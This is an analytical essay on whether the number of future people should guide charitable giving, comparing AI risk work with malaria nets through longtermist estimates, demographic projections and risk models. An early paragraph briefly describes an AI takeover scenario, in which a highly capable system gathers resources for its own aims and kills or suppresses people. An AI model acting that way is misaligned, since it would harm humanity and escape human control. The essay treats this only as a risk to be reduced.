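# Can the number of future people decide where to give, and does AI risk work hold up if the future counts for little?

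## The argument from the number of future people

Cause prioritisation is the practice of deciding which broad problems should get limited money and effort. Foundations and governments do it whether or not they use the name, but the people who have developed a method for it mostly belong to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with the resources they have. Hayley Clatterbuck, a philosopher at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, describes the usual shortlist in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) as global health, animal welfare and the prevention of catastrophes.

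Suppose a donor with a large sum to give is choosing between mosquito nets, campaigns against cages on egg farms, and AI risk work, which includes research, policy and other efforts to lower the chance of a catastrophe caused by advanced AI. There is good evidence that nets save lives in malarial regions, and the cage campaigns change the living conditions of a very large number of hens. AI risk work has no comparable record, since nobody can point to a person who is alive because of it. A donor who went by track record would probably not fund it. Yet several philosophers hold that it does thousands of times more good per dollar than the nets, because of the number of people who may live after us.

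The philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, divide AI risk work into technical safety research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and policy work, such as getting countries and companies to cooperate. They are concerned with two disasters. In a takeover, a system far more capable than any human gathers resources for its own aims and kills or permanently suppresses people who might get in its way. In an entrenchment, an authoritarian state builds such a system first and uses it to make its rule permanent. Both are existential risks, a term that covers human extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

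### What extinction takes away

The standard argument that extinction is different in kind from a very large disaster comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Near the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before it, and Parfit asks which of the two differences is greater. The first difference is greater in number of deaths. At today's population, the 99% war would kill about 8.1 billion people, and killing everyone would add another 82 million. Parfit nonetheless thought the second difference was much greater, because the survivors of a 99% war could rebuild. Civilisation is a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, so the last 82 million deaths would also prevent nearly all of human history.

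Parfit gave two independent reasons to care about this. A classical utilitarian would care about the lost happiness. Someone who sees little value in a mere sum of happiness may still care about science, art and progress towards a just world, whose highest achievements presumably lie ahead. Both reasons apply only if the survivors would recover. If 82 million people scattered over a ruined planet would die out anyway, both wars would end in extinction, a few generations apart.

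Most people do not share Parfit's judgement when they first meet the case. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) gave members of the British public a version in which 80% of people die instead of 99%. Among respondents who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, only 23% thought the difference between 80% dead and extinction was the larger one. The share rose to 50% when respondents were asked to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they were given a description of a long and extremely happy future. So a good part of the disagreement comes from whether people consider the long-term consequences when they answer, and much of the rest from how good they expect the future to be.

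Priorities seem harder to shift. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to rank eight social issues. On average, reducing the risk of extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In a separate experiment, they gave people 10 to 15 minutes of training in the philosophers' reasoning, but it made no difference to how highly people ranked reducing extinction risk. These results don't show who is right, but they do mean that the argument from numbers can't be defended as common sense made explicit, and that its premises need a defense of their own.

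### The premises

The argument took its modern form in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), a short paper in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many lives go unlived while humanity stays on Earth. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly 10^13 stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would prevent more than ten trillion lives. If computers could also run minds, the figure would be about 10^29 lives a second.

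Bostrom concludes that safety matters more than speed, though he grants that the argument seems at first to favor haste. Nothing we do could plausibly delay settlement by more than years or decades, whereas galaxies last for billions of years. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so a utilitarian should accept a delay of ten million years to cut the risk that settlement never happens by one percentage point. Ten years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom made the same point without assuming that people settle space. A billion people living on Earth at any one time for a billion years comes to about 10^16 lives, or ten thousand trillion. Cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point is then worth a hundred million lives.

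Greaves and MacAskill turned this into a general thesis called strong longtermism, the view that the best options today are best mainly because of their effects on the far future, which they take to begin about a century from now. They restrict the claim to the most important decisions, including how to spend money when no cause is ruled out and how to choose a career. To defend it, they use the good a dollar does through malaria nets as a rough upper limit on what a dollar can do in the near future. They then look for just one option whose expected benefits to the far future are many times greater. The argument needs four premises.

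1. *Empirical.* The future may hold an enormous number of people.
2. *Moral.* A life counts for the same whenever someone lives it, and an additional good life makes the world better.
3. *Empirical.* Money spent now can change the chance that those lives happen, and the change will last.
4. *Decision-making.* The better option is the one with the higher expected value, even when the chance of making any difference is minute.

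These imply that lowering existential risk does more good than anything whose benefits end within a century, provided the numbers are anywhere near as large as the proponents think.

An option's expected value is the sum of its possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) illustrates this with a lottery ticket, where a 1% chance of £300 is worth £3. Applied to lives, the rule makes a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people as good as saving 100 for certain. Few people object to that, but the rule becomes contentious when the probability is tiny, and Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the likelier ways their argument could fail.

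The moral premise has two parts, and a person can accept one without the other. The first is that a harm matters no less merely because it happens later. Greaves and MacAskill concede that even a modest discount for lateness would defeat the argument. The second is that it is a loss if people who could have existed never do. Anyone with a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, will reject this second part. The argument also rests on an unstated assumption that future lives would on average be worth living. Population estimates can't establish any of these claims, so a donor has to decide what an extra life is worth before a figure such as 10^16 future people can help them choose where to give.

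A natural worry is that the effects of anything done today will fade. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley answer it by comparing the world to a golf ball on a windy green. The wind pushes the ball about, and no single gust matters for long unless the ball drops into a hole, where it stays. Extinction is such a hole, and a world under the permanent control of an AI system may be another. An action that changes the odds of falling into one has effects that do not fade. This is a good answer to the claim that *nothing* we do could matter in a million years, but it leaves open how much a given sum of money changes the odds, and the evidence on that is thin.

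For AI, Greaves and MacAskill suppose at least a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the century, which they consider very cautious because expert estimates tend to fall between 1% and 10%. They then suppose that $1 billion, carefully spent, would prevent the catastrophe in 1% of the cases where it would otherwise occur. Together, these assumptions mean the spending cuts the risk by 0.001 percentage points. With 10^14 future people, the smallest of their population estimates, each $100 does as much good as saving 100 lives, compared with 0.025 lives for the same money spent on nets. With 10^24 people, their main estimate, it does as much good as saving a trillion lives. They acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence supports such figures, and they list the cost-effectiveness numbers among the weakest points of their case. But the number of future people is so large that even if the estimated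 effect of the spending were a thousand times too high, AI risk work would still do four times as much good as nets on the smallest population estimate, and far more on the others. Much of the disagreement between the argument's critics and defenders is about whether this makes it robust or merely insensitive to evidence.

The conclusion has two limits that matter to the donor. First, it is a claim about the next dollar. When Greaves and MacAskill wrote, they knew of only one major foundation with AI safety and policy as a key focus, spending under $30 million a year on it. They were unsure whether their thesis would hold in a world that already spent a tenth of its income on the long term. Second, Greaves and Tarsney later accepted, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism, and they reached no firm verdict on more expansive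 forms.

The other limit is that showing an option is best doesn't show that anyone is required to choose it. Greaves and MacAskill therefore add the principle that when one option is far better than the rest and choosing it requires comparatively little sacrifice, the chooser ought to take it. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen rejects a principle of this kind, under which high stakes make other moral constraints and personal prerogatives insignificant. The dispute matters a great deal for a government deciding how much to tax living citizens on behalf of people who may never exist, but less for someone who has already set the money aside and only wants to know where it will do the most good.

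### The cost of an expected life

A single formula allows the donor to compare options under different assumptions:

**cost per expected life saved = cost / (reduction in risk × lives at stake)**

Researchers usually state small changes in extinction risk in basis points. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, or one chance in 10,000. Suppose that $1 billion of AI risk work removes one basis point of risk, and count only people now alive, who number 8.2 billion according to the US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026). The expected number of lives saved is 0.0001 × 8.2 billion, or 820,000, and the cost is about $1,220 each. Now put 10^16 future lives in place of the 8.2 billion. The expected number saved becomes a trillion and the cost falls to a tenth of a cent. (Adding the present population back in would change nothing visible, as it is less than a millionth of the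 total.)

The result is an expected value. In 9,999 cases out of 10,000, the billion dollars makes no difference to whether humanity survives, and in the remaining case it saves everyone. The reduction in risk also has to be a net figure because, as Clatterbuck stresses, a project meant to lower a risk may raise it. The formula also assumes the catastrophe kills everyone, which an entrenched dictatorship would not do.

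One basis point per billion dollars is an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic, but it is within the range of 0.1 to 10 basis points that Clatterbuck reports as typical of surveys of researchers in the field. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of 0.001%, or 0.1 basis points, is at the bottom of that range.

| Risk removed by $1 billion | Cost per life, 8.2 billion present people | Cost per life, 10^16 future people |
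|---|---|---|
| 0.1 basis points | $12,200 | 1 cent |
| 1 basis point | $1,220 | 0.1 cents |
| 10 basis points | $122 | 0.01 cents |

Nets save a life for around $4,000, on the figure that Greaves and MacAskill use. In the right-hand column AI risk work wins whatever the row, and would go on winning until the billion dollars bought less than a four-millionth of a basis point. In the middle column the result turns on the row, and the break-even point is about 0.3 basis points. (The hens do not fit into the table at all, because comparing them with the other two requires a view on how much a hen's suffering counts beside a person's.)

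People often confuse two questions: whether the number of future people should decide where to give, and whether the case for AI risk work depends on that number. The answer to the first depends on the premises above. On the second, a donor who ignores all future lives can still use the middle column, where AI risk work sometimes costs three times as much as nets and sometimes a thirtieth as much. Even someone who counts all 10^16 future lives may doubt that anyone knows how to make AI safer, or fear that the attempt will backfire.

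Asteroid defence does not hold up against nets if the future counts for little. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley cite an estimate that a $20 billion system for deflecting asteroids would halve a one-in-a-million chance of an extinction-level impact this century. With 10^14 future people, that comes to $400 per life saved, a tenth of the price of saving a life with nets. If only the present population counts, it comes to about $4.9 million, because the risk is so small to begin with. The risk from AI is thousands of times larger if the experts are even roughly right, so the question remains open for AI risk work.

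In 2003, Bostrom had already considered the view that only people now alive count. On that view, sudden extinction would take perhaps 40 years of life from each person, a disaster broadly comparable to world poverty, hunger and disease. Reducing the risk would then be very important but would not dominate all other causes, and the choice of cause would depend on detailed calculations of where a particular person could contribute most.

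## Estimating how many people the future could hold

Nearly all estimates of the future population multiply the number of people who live in an average century by the number of centuries. They usually use a lifespan of a hundred years, so the population at any one time is also the number of lives per century. Bostrom used this method to reach 10^16, the number of people who could live on Earth if humanity lasted as long as the planet stays habitable. To work out an expected value, a donor instead needs the average of the possible totals, weighted by their probabilities.

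*How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry 2021), a report for the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, seems to have been the first serious attempt to estimate the total number of future lives. It estimates that the future holds at least 10^14 lives in expectation if humanity never leaves Earth. Allowing for space settlement and for minds that run on computers raises the figure to about 10^30.

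### A future on Earth

Newberry first estimates how long humanity would last if only nature threatened it. It would be very surprising that humans are still here if the yearly risk of natural extinction had been high. From the age of the species, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall concluded that this risk is probably below 1 in 87,000, which implies an expected lifespan of at least 87,000 years. Mammal species typically last between one and ten million years, and mass extinctions come tens of millions of years apart, which suggest a longer lifespan. Newberry settles on a million years. Assuming 11 billion people are alive at any time, the United Nations' projection for 2100 when Newberry wrote, that gives about 10^14 (a hundred trillion) lives, which is also the smallest estimate that Greaves and MacAskill use.

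This leaves out the disasters that people might bring on themselves. Newberry cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 17% chance of existential catastrophe over the next century, but replies that an early catastrophe can take away at most a million years, while a civilisation that learned to control its risks might last for hundreds of millions. Even a 50% chance of early extinction would only halve the average. The reply is sound, but it assumes that the risk will eventually fall. If the risk stayed at 17% per century, humanity could expect to last about six more centuries.

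The figure of 11 billion is also less cautious than it looks. Newberry defends it by pointing out that most estimates of how many people the Earth can support exceed four billion, and some are in the trillions. But those are estimates of the maximum population, and how close we get to it depends on how many children people have.

### Space settlement and digital minds

Newberry then widens the scenario from the Solar System to the Milky Way, and from there to the affectable universe, meaning every galaxy that people could still reach or influence. The table gives the number of lives in each case if that future comes about.

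| Where people live | Biological lives | Digital lives |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^27 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^36 | 10^45 |
| Affectable universe | 10^45 | 10^54 |

The Solar System estimate is based on the Sun's energy output. The Sun gives out about two billion times the power that sustains life on Earth, so if Earth's share supports 11 billion people, the whole output could support about 2 × 10^19. Newberry assumes that humanity's time in the Solar System will last between one million years and the Sun's remaining five billion, with every duration in between equally likely. The average is then about 2.5 billion years, half the maximum, and the fossil evidence behind the minimum has almost no effect on it.

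For the Milky Way, Newberry multiplies the capacity of the Solar System by the number of stars, at least 100 billion, and reports 10^25 lives per century. The multiplication actually gives about 10^30. Newberry calls the report a working draft that probably contains errors. Correcting this one only strengthens the conclusion, though it is strange that an estimate can be too low by a factor of 100,000 and still support the same conclusion.

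Including digital minds raises the estimate in every row. Newberry supposes that 1% of the available sunlight goes to running them and that each needs roughly 20 watts, as a human brain does. On Earth alone, that would support on the order of a hundred trillion minds at once. As evidence that such minds are a real possibility, Newberry cites surveys in which most machine-learning experts expected AI to eventually match or outdo people at most kinds of work, but grants that such a system need not be a person in the moral sense. A machine could do every human job without being someone whose life can go well or badly, so forecasts of AI's abilities are weak evidence about whether there will be digital people.

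Bostrom's largest figures assume the same two expansions, into space and onto computers. The 2013 paper that gives 10^16 lives for Earth also gives 10^52, assuming that civilisation spreads through the reachable universe and that its minds run mainly on computers. In *How big is the cosmic endowment* (2014), a passage from the book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom supposed that one star in ten has a planet people could make habitable, and that each of these planets holds a billion people for a billion years. That again gives 10^16 lives per planet, or 10^35 in total with about 10^20 stars in reach. With minds run on computers, the total rises to 10^58, a million times the 2013 figure of 10^52. Bostrom meant all of these as cautious estimates of what is possible, and Newberry points out that none of them is an estimate of how many people to expect.

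### Why the least likely futures decide the average

Suppose someone is almost certain that humanity will stay on Earth for a million years, and gives only a one-in-a-million chance to a future with 10^30 lives. The Earthbound future contributes 10^14 lives to the expected total, while the larger future contributes 10^24, ten billion times as many. Even at a probability of one in a trillion, the larger future contributes 10^18. The two contributions are equal only when its probability falls to 10^-16, or one in ten quadrillion.

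Nobody has evidence about space settlement that could tell one in a trillion from one in ten thousand trillion. Yet the expected total differs between them by a factor of several thousand, while the things that people can study, such as asteroids, fossils and birth rates, hardly affect it. (Whether so small a probability should count in full is a separate dispute in decision theory.)

Newberry's headline figure of 10^30 expected lives shows the difficulty. Newberry doesn't state the probabilities behind it, and invites readers to enter their own in an online model. But the table above puts limits on them. If settling the affectable universe would mean 10^45 biological lives, its probability can be at most 10^-15 for the expected total to be 10^30. Newberry also argues that it would be unduly sceptical to think travel between galaxies close to impossible. A reader who agreed and chose a probability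 of one in a million would get 10^39, a billion times the headline figure.

The pessimistic estimate, by contrast, looks too high. Newberry describes an "extremely conservative reader" who gives no chance to settling the Milky Way or anything beyond it, a 1 in 10,000 chance to settling the Solar System, and a trillionth of future resources to digital minds. Newberry puts this reader's expected number of future lives at 10^28, but the report's own inputs give about 10^23. A 1 in 10,000 chance of 10^27 lives in the Solar System is 10^23, and digital minds add about a tenth of a percent. Perhaps the online model draws its inputs from wide ranges, which would pull the average up. If not, the published figure is a hundred thousand times too high, though the corrected one is still a billion times the Earthbound estimate.

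Some philosophers think that probability alone can rule out such totals. In the Doomsday Argument, which Newberry attributes to Brandon Carter, everyone who will ever live is lined up in order of birth. Only a small fraction of them can be near the front, so if 10^30 people are still to come, it would be an extraordinary coincidence that everyone alive today is in the first ten-billionth of a billionth of the line. Newberry replies that the argument is highly contentious and at most gives a starting estimate that other evidence can change. On one rival principle, a person should reason as if drawn at random from all *possible* people. A larger future then makes it more probable that the person exists, which exactly cancels the argument.

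Newberry adds that the Doomsday Argument, if accepted, implies an infinite expected population. That is correct, but it gives little reassurance that the future will be long, because the same distribution gives an even chance that fewer people will be born from now on than have been born already.

### How many births demographers expect

Even the Earthbound estimate assumes that every generation replaces itself. The United Nations (2024) expects the world's population to rise from 8.2 billion to around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. The 2100 figure is about 700 million lower than it expected a decade earlier. Over that decade, its estimate of the chance that the population will peak this century rose from 30% to 80%, according to ThePrint's *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates*.

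The peak may come sooner. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick argue that world fertility has probably now fallen below replacement, the slightly more than two children per woman needed for each generation to replace the last (abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World*, 2026). They expect the population to peak in 2056 at about 9 billion, as the Chinese outlet Red Star News (红星新闻, 2026) reported in *新研究*. Fernández-Villaverde also objects that official projections assume fertility will recover in places such as South Korea, which he says "does not make a lot of sense" (quoted in AEI's *The global fertility crisis is worse than you think*).

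What happens after the population peaks matters far more than the difference between 9 and 10.3 billion, which is negligible on the scale of Newberry's estimates. *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2024) follows the UN's figures to 2100 and then assumes that every country gradually moves towards the same long-run fertility rate. Its model tracks each age group as it grows older, has children and dies. If the long-run rate were 1.66 children per woman, the American rate in 2020, only 26 billion more people would ever be born. About 120 billion people have been born so far, so about four-fifths of all human births would already have happened. At East Asia's rate of 1.2, the population would fall to a billion by 2340.

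Two members of that team, Geruso and Spears (2023), compared their estimate with a longtermist one in *With a Whimper*. They used a diagram from William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* in which each stick figure stands for ten billion future people. MacAskill's calculation keeps the population at ten billion for 500 million years, which would take five million figures to show. Their own estimate takes three, and any long-run fertility rate between 1.0 and 1.8 gives two or three.

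There is good evidence against assuming that fertility will rebound. Geruso and Spears looked at the 27 countries with good records where the average number of children women have over their lives has fallen below 1.9, counting women born since 1950. The average has not since risen back above 2 in any of them. They also cite a forecast by Raftery and Ševčíková that gives a 90% chance of fertility below replacement through to 2300. In a later paper, *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (2026), they call persistent low fertility "a likely future". However, the record covers only a few generations, while a million-year estimate covers tens of thousands.

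The simplest reply is that fertility may recover. When Spears and colleagues modelled a recovery, the population settled at about 8 billion if fertility began returning to replacement level in 2125, and at between 2 and 8 billion if it began in 2175, depending on how low fertility fell first. The delay matters a great deal to the people of those centuries, but a population of three billion sustained for a million years would still mean 3 × 10^13 lives, within a factor of four of Newberry's Earthbound figure.

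A recovery could also come from groups that keep having large families. Geruso and Spears argue that fertility is falling in those groups too, and that many of their children leave. They cite an estimate that differences in fertility between families raise the overall rate by about 4%, and simulations in which a high-fertility minority takes about seven centuries to make a major difference. A delay of seven centuries matters little over a million years, so their reply works only if a much smaller population would be in danger before the recovery came. Their main worry is that a world of a few million people, or a few hundred million, might not survive a disaster that a larger one could.

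Geruso and Spears found that payments and other incentives can shift annual birth figures but have so far done little to change how many children women have over their lives. Technology is harder to dismiss. They allow that artificial wombs, robot nannies or minds without bodies might one day solve the problem, but doubt that anyone should count on this happening before the number of scientists and engineers shrinks. There is much less reason for that doubt if AI systems can do the research instead.

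According to The Conversation's *What pronatalists get wrong about population data*, most population scientists avoid projecting more than a century ahead because such projections are usually wrong. Spears and colleagues present their own scenarios as answers to "what if" questions, not as forecasts. The wide range in recent projections supports this caution. IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) describes new projections by the demographer Samir KC, in which the population in 2300 is 4.2 billion in the central scenario but ranges from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion across the four scenarios.

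The demographic evidence changes estimates of the typical future population far more than it changes the average. Suppose there is a 90% chance that low fertility is permanent, which goes well beyond what Raftery and Ševčíková forecast, and a 10% chance of recovery followed by Newberry's 10^14 lives. The low-fertility future contributes about 23 billion lives to the expected total, and the recovery contributes ten trillion. The average falls to about a tenth of Newberry's figure, but there is a 90% chance that the future holds hundreds of times fewer people than that average. The philosopher David Thorstad criticizes models of existential risk for neglecting population dynamics, but the omission makes little difference to a donor who looks only at the average.

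### What the numbers can support

Some of the inputs are much easier to check than others. Population forecasts a few decades ahead have a track record. Geruso and Spears note that the UN's 1990 projection for 2025 was off by only 3.6%, largely because most of the parents in such a forecast are already alive. Projections to 2300 have no such record, since they depend on the choices of people not yet born. *Very long range global population scenarios to 2300*, by Gietel-Basten, Lutz and Scherbov, found that a long-run rate of about 1.5 children per woman leads to fewer than 3 billion people by 2200, and a rate of about 2.5 to more than 33 billion.

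| Input | What it rests on | How far the published figures differ |
|---|---|---|
| Population in 2100 | Forecasts with a track record | 1.6-fold |
| Population in 2300 | Assumptions about fertility | 16-fold |
| Time left on Earth | Fossils and the lifespans of other species | 1,000-fold |
| Settlement of the Solar System | Physics for the capacity, a guess for the probability | 10^13-fold |
| Minds on computers across the reachable universe | A guess about both technology and moral status | 10^23-fold |

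The last two rows compare a future with the expansion to one without it. We can calculate from physics how much power the Sun gives out, but not whether anyone will use it to support people. The uncertainty is therefore largest where there is no evidence, and almost all of the expected total comes from the bottom of the table.

It is still reasonable to think the number of future people is probably large, provided humanity avoids an early extinction. Even the low-fertility projection of 26 billion future births is more than three times the number of people now alive. That may be all a donor needs to know to choose between AI risk work and nets. If $1 billion removes 0.1 basis points of risk, as Greaves and MacAskill assume, AI risk work matches nets that save a life for $4,000 once 25 billion lives are at stake, slightly fewer than in the low-fertility projection. If the assumed effect is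 a thousand times too large, the threshold becomes 25 trillion lives, or about 230,000 years at 11 billion people per century. The ranking then depends on whether humanity lasts that long, and birth rates are very little help in predicting that.

Choosing among causes that all aim at the far future requires a much more precise estimate. Suppose one project would guarantee the entire Earthbound future of 10^14 lives, while another would raise the chance of a settled future with 10^30 lives by one in a trillion. The second project is worth ten thousand times as much in expected lives. If the settled future holds 10^24 lives instead, the first is worth a hundred times as much as the second.

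## Working out what a lower risk of extinction is worth

If $1 billion removes one basis point of extinction risk and 10^16 future lives are at stake, each expected life costs a tenth of a cent. This calculation assumes that if humanity survives the present danger, it is certain to survive all the later ones. A person born half a million years from now can exist only if humanity survives the 5,000 centuries in between. If every century carried the 17% risk that Ord gives for this one, there would almost certainly be nobody left by then, however many people the planet could feed. The number of lives a donation can be expected to save therefore depends partly on later risks that the donation will not reduce.

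### The same risk in every century

Ord devised a simple model of the problem, which Thorstad develops in *High risk, low reward* (2023). Suppose that each century of human life is worth v and carries a risk r of extinction. A century's value counts only if humanity survives it, and nothing of value comes after extinction. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

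**v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r**

At an extinction risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four times as much as one century. At 0.1%, it is worth 999 times as much.

Now suppose the donor cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The chance of extinction this century falls by f × r. When the cut makes the difference, humanity gains the present century and everything it could expect afterwards, which comes to v + v(1 − r)/r, or v/r. Multiplying the two gives

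**gain = (f × r) × (v/r) = f × v**

The gain from cutting this century's risk by a given proportion doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth removes two percentage points, and survival is worth 5v, so the gain is 0.1v. Cutting a 2% risk by a tenth removes 0.2 percentage points, but survival is worth 50v, so the gain is also 0.1v. Even eliminating this century's risk would gain no more than v.

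This is awkward for people who argue that extinction risk deserves the most money *because* it is so high. In this model, a proportional cut is worth the same however high the risk is, and if money instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, it does less good when the risk is higher. Cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.5v when the risk is 0.2% per century, but only 0.005v when it is 20%, because humanity, if saved this century, would probably go extinct in one of the next few.

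Thorstad looks for changes to the model that would restore a very high value for reducing risk. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% per century, and we cut this century's risk by a tenth. If value grows in proportion to time, so that the tenth century is worth ten times as much as this one, the gain is 0.5v. If value grows with the square of time, the gain is 4.5v. If every century is worth the same, even cutting the risk by a tenth in all of them gains only five-ninths of v. Growth matters far more when the risk is low, because at 20% humanity is unlikely to survive long enough to benefit from it. At 0.02% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains about five million v if value grows with the square of time.

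### If the danger passes

People who think the risk is high now rarely expect it to stay high. Many believe that technology has given humanity the means to destroy itself, but that the risk will fall to almost nothing if we survive the current period. Thorstad, following the astronomer Carl Sagan, calls this period the time of perils.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% this century and 0.01% in each later one. If we survive this century, the formula for constant risk gives the later centuries a value of v × 0.9999/0.0001, or 9,999v. Adding the value of this century, v, makes survival worth 10,000v. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth still removes two percentage points, but the gain is now 200v, 2,000 times as much as before.

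A donor who isn't sure which model is right can average their results, weighted by credence (degree of confidence). With 99% credence in constant risk and 1% in the time of perils, the gain is 0.99 × 0.1v + 0.01 × 200v, or roughly 2.1v. About 95% of that comes from the time of perils model, which the donor thinks is almost certainly false.

The last column below converts these values into a cost per life, assuming, as before, that $1 billion removes one basis point of risk and that each century holds 8.2 billion lives.

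| What the donor believes | Value of surviving this century | Gain from cutting the risk by a tenth | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% risk in every century | 5v | 0.1v | $244 |
| 20% now, 0.01% in each later century | 10,000v | 200v | 12 cents |
| 99% credence in the first row, 1% in the second | 105v | 2.1v | $12 |

On the most pessimistic row, counting the entire future makes AI risk work look only five times as good as it does when we count only present people. The cost per life is far above a tenth of a cent, but it is still below the $4,000 for mosquito nets, and would be even if the billion dollars removed only a tenth of a basis point of risk. If it removed a hundredth, the cost would be $24,400, and nets would be the better buy. So under the constant-risk model, AI risk work can still be a good buy, but whether it beats nets depends on how much it lowers the risk.

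The 200v also assumes that the danger ends after this century. Thorstad works out the value of the same cut when the perilous period lasts longer, with a 20% risk in each of its centuries. (The top row of this table follows from the same formula.)

| Length of the perilous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2v | 20v | 200v |
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
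| 5 centuries | 0.9v | 8.3v | 82v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 26.9v |
| 20 centuries | 0.1v | 0.4v | 3v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend and a long life follows, it makes sense to put a lot of resources into surviving it. If the danger lasts a year, the person is almost certain to die whatever they do, and would be better off enjoying their remaining days.

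### Why would the risk fall?

Much now depends on whether later centuries will be thousands of times safer, and Thorstad doubts that they will. People usually attribute today's high risk to powerful new technology, and future technology will be more powerful still, so it seems the risk should rise. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad replies that neither says how much wiser, or how this would make us so much safer. For example, nations might become more united. If a country with 5% of the world's population began to act for everyone, it would be protecting twenty times as many people, which might make it care twenty times as much about extinction. That would be a huge political change, but a twentyfold increase in concern is far too small to make later centuries thousands of times safer.

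Thorstad has more respect for an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people get richer, an extra purchase means less to them and staying alive means more, so a rational society will shift its spending towards safety and may drive the risk down towards zero. But Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of the risk, while the people most worried about extinction mainly fear AI and engineered pandemics, which come from advances in technology. Safety research can also create risks, since a system for deflecting asteroids could be used to send one towards the Earth.

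Thorstad sets aside one further possibility, that a powerful AI system that did what people intended might protect humanity from every other danger. This possibility matters more than the others to a donor considering AI risk work. *Charting the precipice*, a report for Rethink Priorities (Bernard, 2023), breaks this version of the argument into 18 premises. AI must pose a serious threat now, but one that we can reduce. A system that does what people intend must then be able to stop pandemics, wars and any later AI with harmful aims. It must carry on doing what people intend indefinitely, and never come under the control of people who would misuse it. Other premises concern whether the future will be good, including whether animals and digital minds will avoid suffering too badly in it, and whether adding happy lives makes the world better.

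If all 18 premises are necessary and independent, and each has a 50% chance of being true, the chance that they all hold is 0.00038%. At 75% each, it is 0.56%, and at 90% each, it is 15%. Bernard rightly offers the first two figures only as an illustration, since the result depends heavily on the probability given to each premise. The premises also tend to be true or false together. For example, an AI capable of preventing pandemics would probably also be good at containing other AI systems. Several premises, including the moral ones, are just as necessary for the constant-risk model to give future centuries their full value, so they don't count against the time of perils in particular.

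Still, a donor needs to give the time of perils a probability of about 0.05% for it to contribute as much as the constant-risk model, since 0.05% of 200v is 0.1v. At Bernard's 0.56%, it raises the gain from 0.1v to 1.2v, and at 0.00038% it raises the gain by less than 1%.

### Three mistakes in the arithmetic

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applies this reasoning to some well-known estimates. Thorstad accepts the longtermists' moral premises and their use of expected value, and disputes only their calculations.

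The earliest target of criticism is Bostrom's claim that cutting extinction risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth a hundred million lives. The claim is true if it refers to the *cumulative* risk over the billion years in which Bostrom's 10^16 people would live. But a billion years is ten million centuries, and for humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving them all, the average risk per century must be below about two in a million. Thorstad points out that this is about a hundred thousand times lower than the 15 to 20% risk that many longtermists give for the present century. The cut that Bostrom calls tiny could therefore require an enormous reduction in the risk in every century, and nearly all of those centuries are beyond our control.

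Thorstad's second complaint is that estimates for a single danger ignore the others. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1% of its current level. They assumed that, without extinction, ten billion people would live on Earth at any time for a million years. On the middle of their three estimates of the biological risk, the programme costs $18 to $50 per year of life saved. But people who escape a pandemic may still die in a nuclear war. When Thorstad assumes a total risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the programme affects only this century's risk, the cost rises again to between $35,000 and $100,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health programmes.

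This is a serious correction, but the result depends on biological extinction being very unlikely to begin with, at around one in 10,000 per century. Ord puts the risk from AI at about 10%. If $250 billion cut that risk by a hundredth, from 10% to 9.9%, in this century alone, Thorstad's formula would give a cost of $50 per year of life, half the global health figure. Nobody knows what $250 billion would achieve in either field. But the correction that makes the biosecurity programme look like poor value still leaves an AI programme of the same size and proportional effect looking reasonable, because AI would be a large part of the total risk.

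The third mistake is to confuse how many people a place could support with how many are likely to live there. Geruso and Spears calculated that low birth rates alone could shrink the future population to a few tens of billions. Thorstad argues that population growth matters even if people settle the stars. In a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, settlers spread at a tenth of the speed of light, and a gamble on preventing extinction beats global health spending if the risk is below about 1.3% per century. If the settlers instead spend a thousand years filling each planet before moving on, the risk has to be below about 0.15%.

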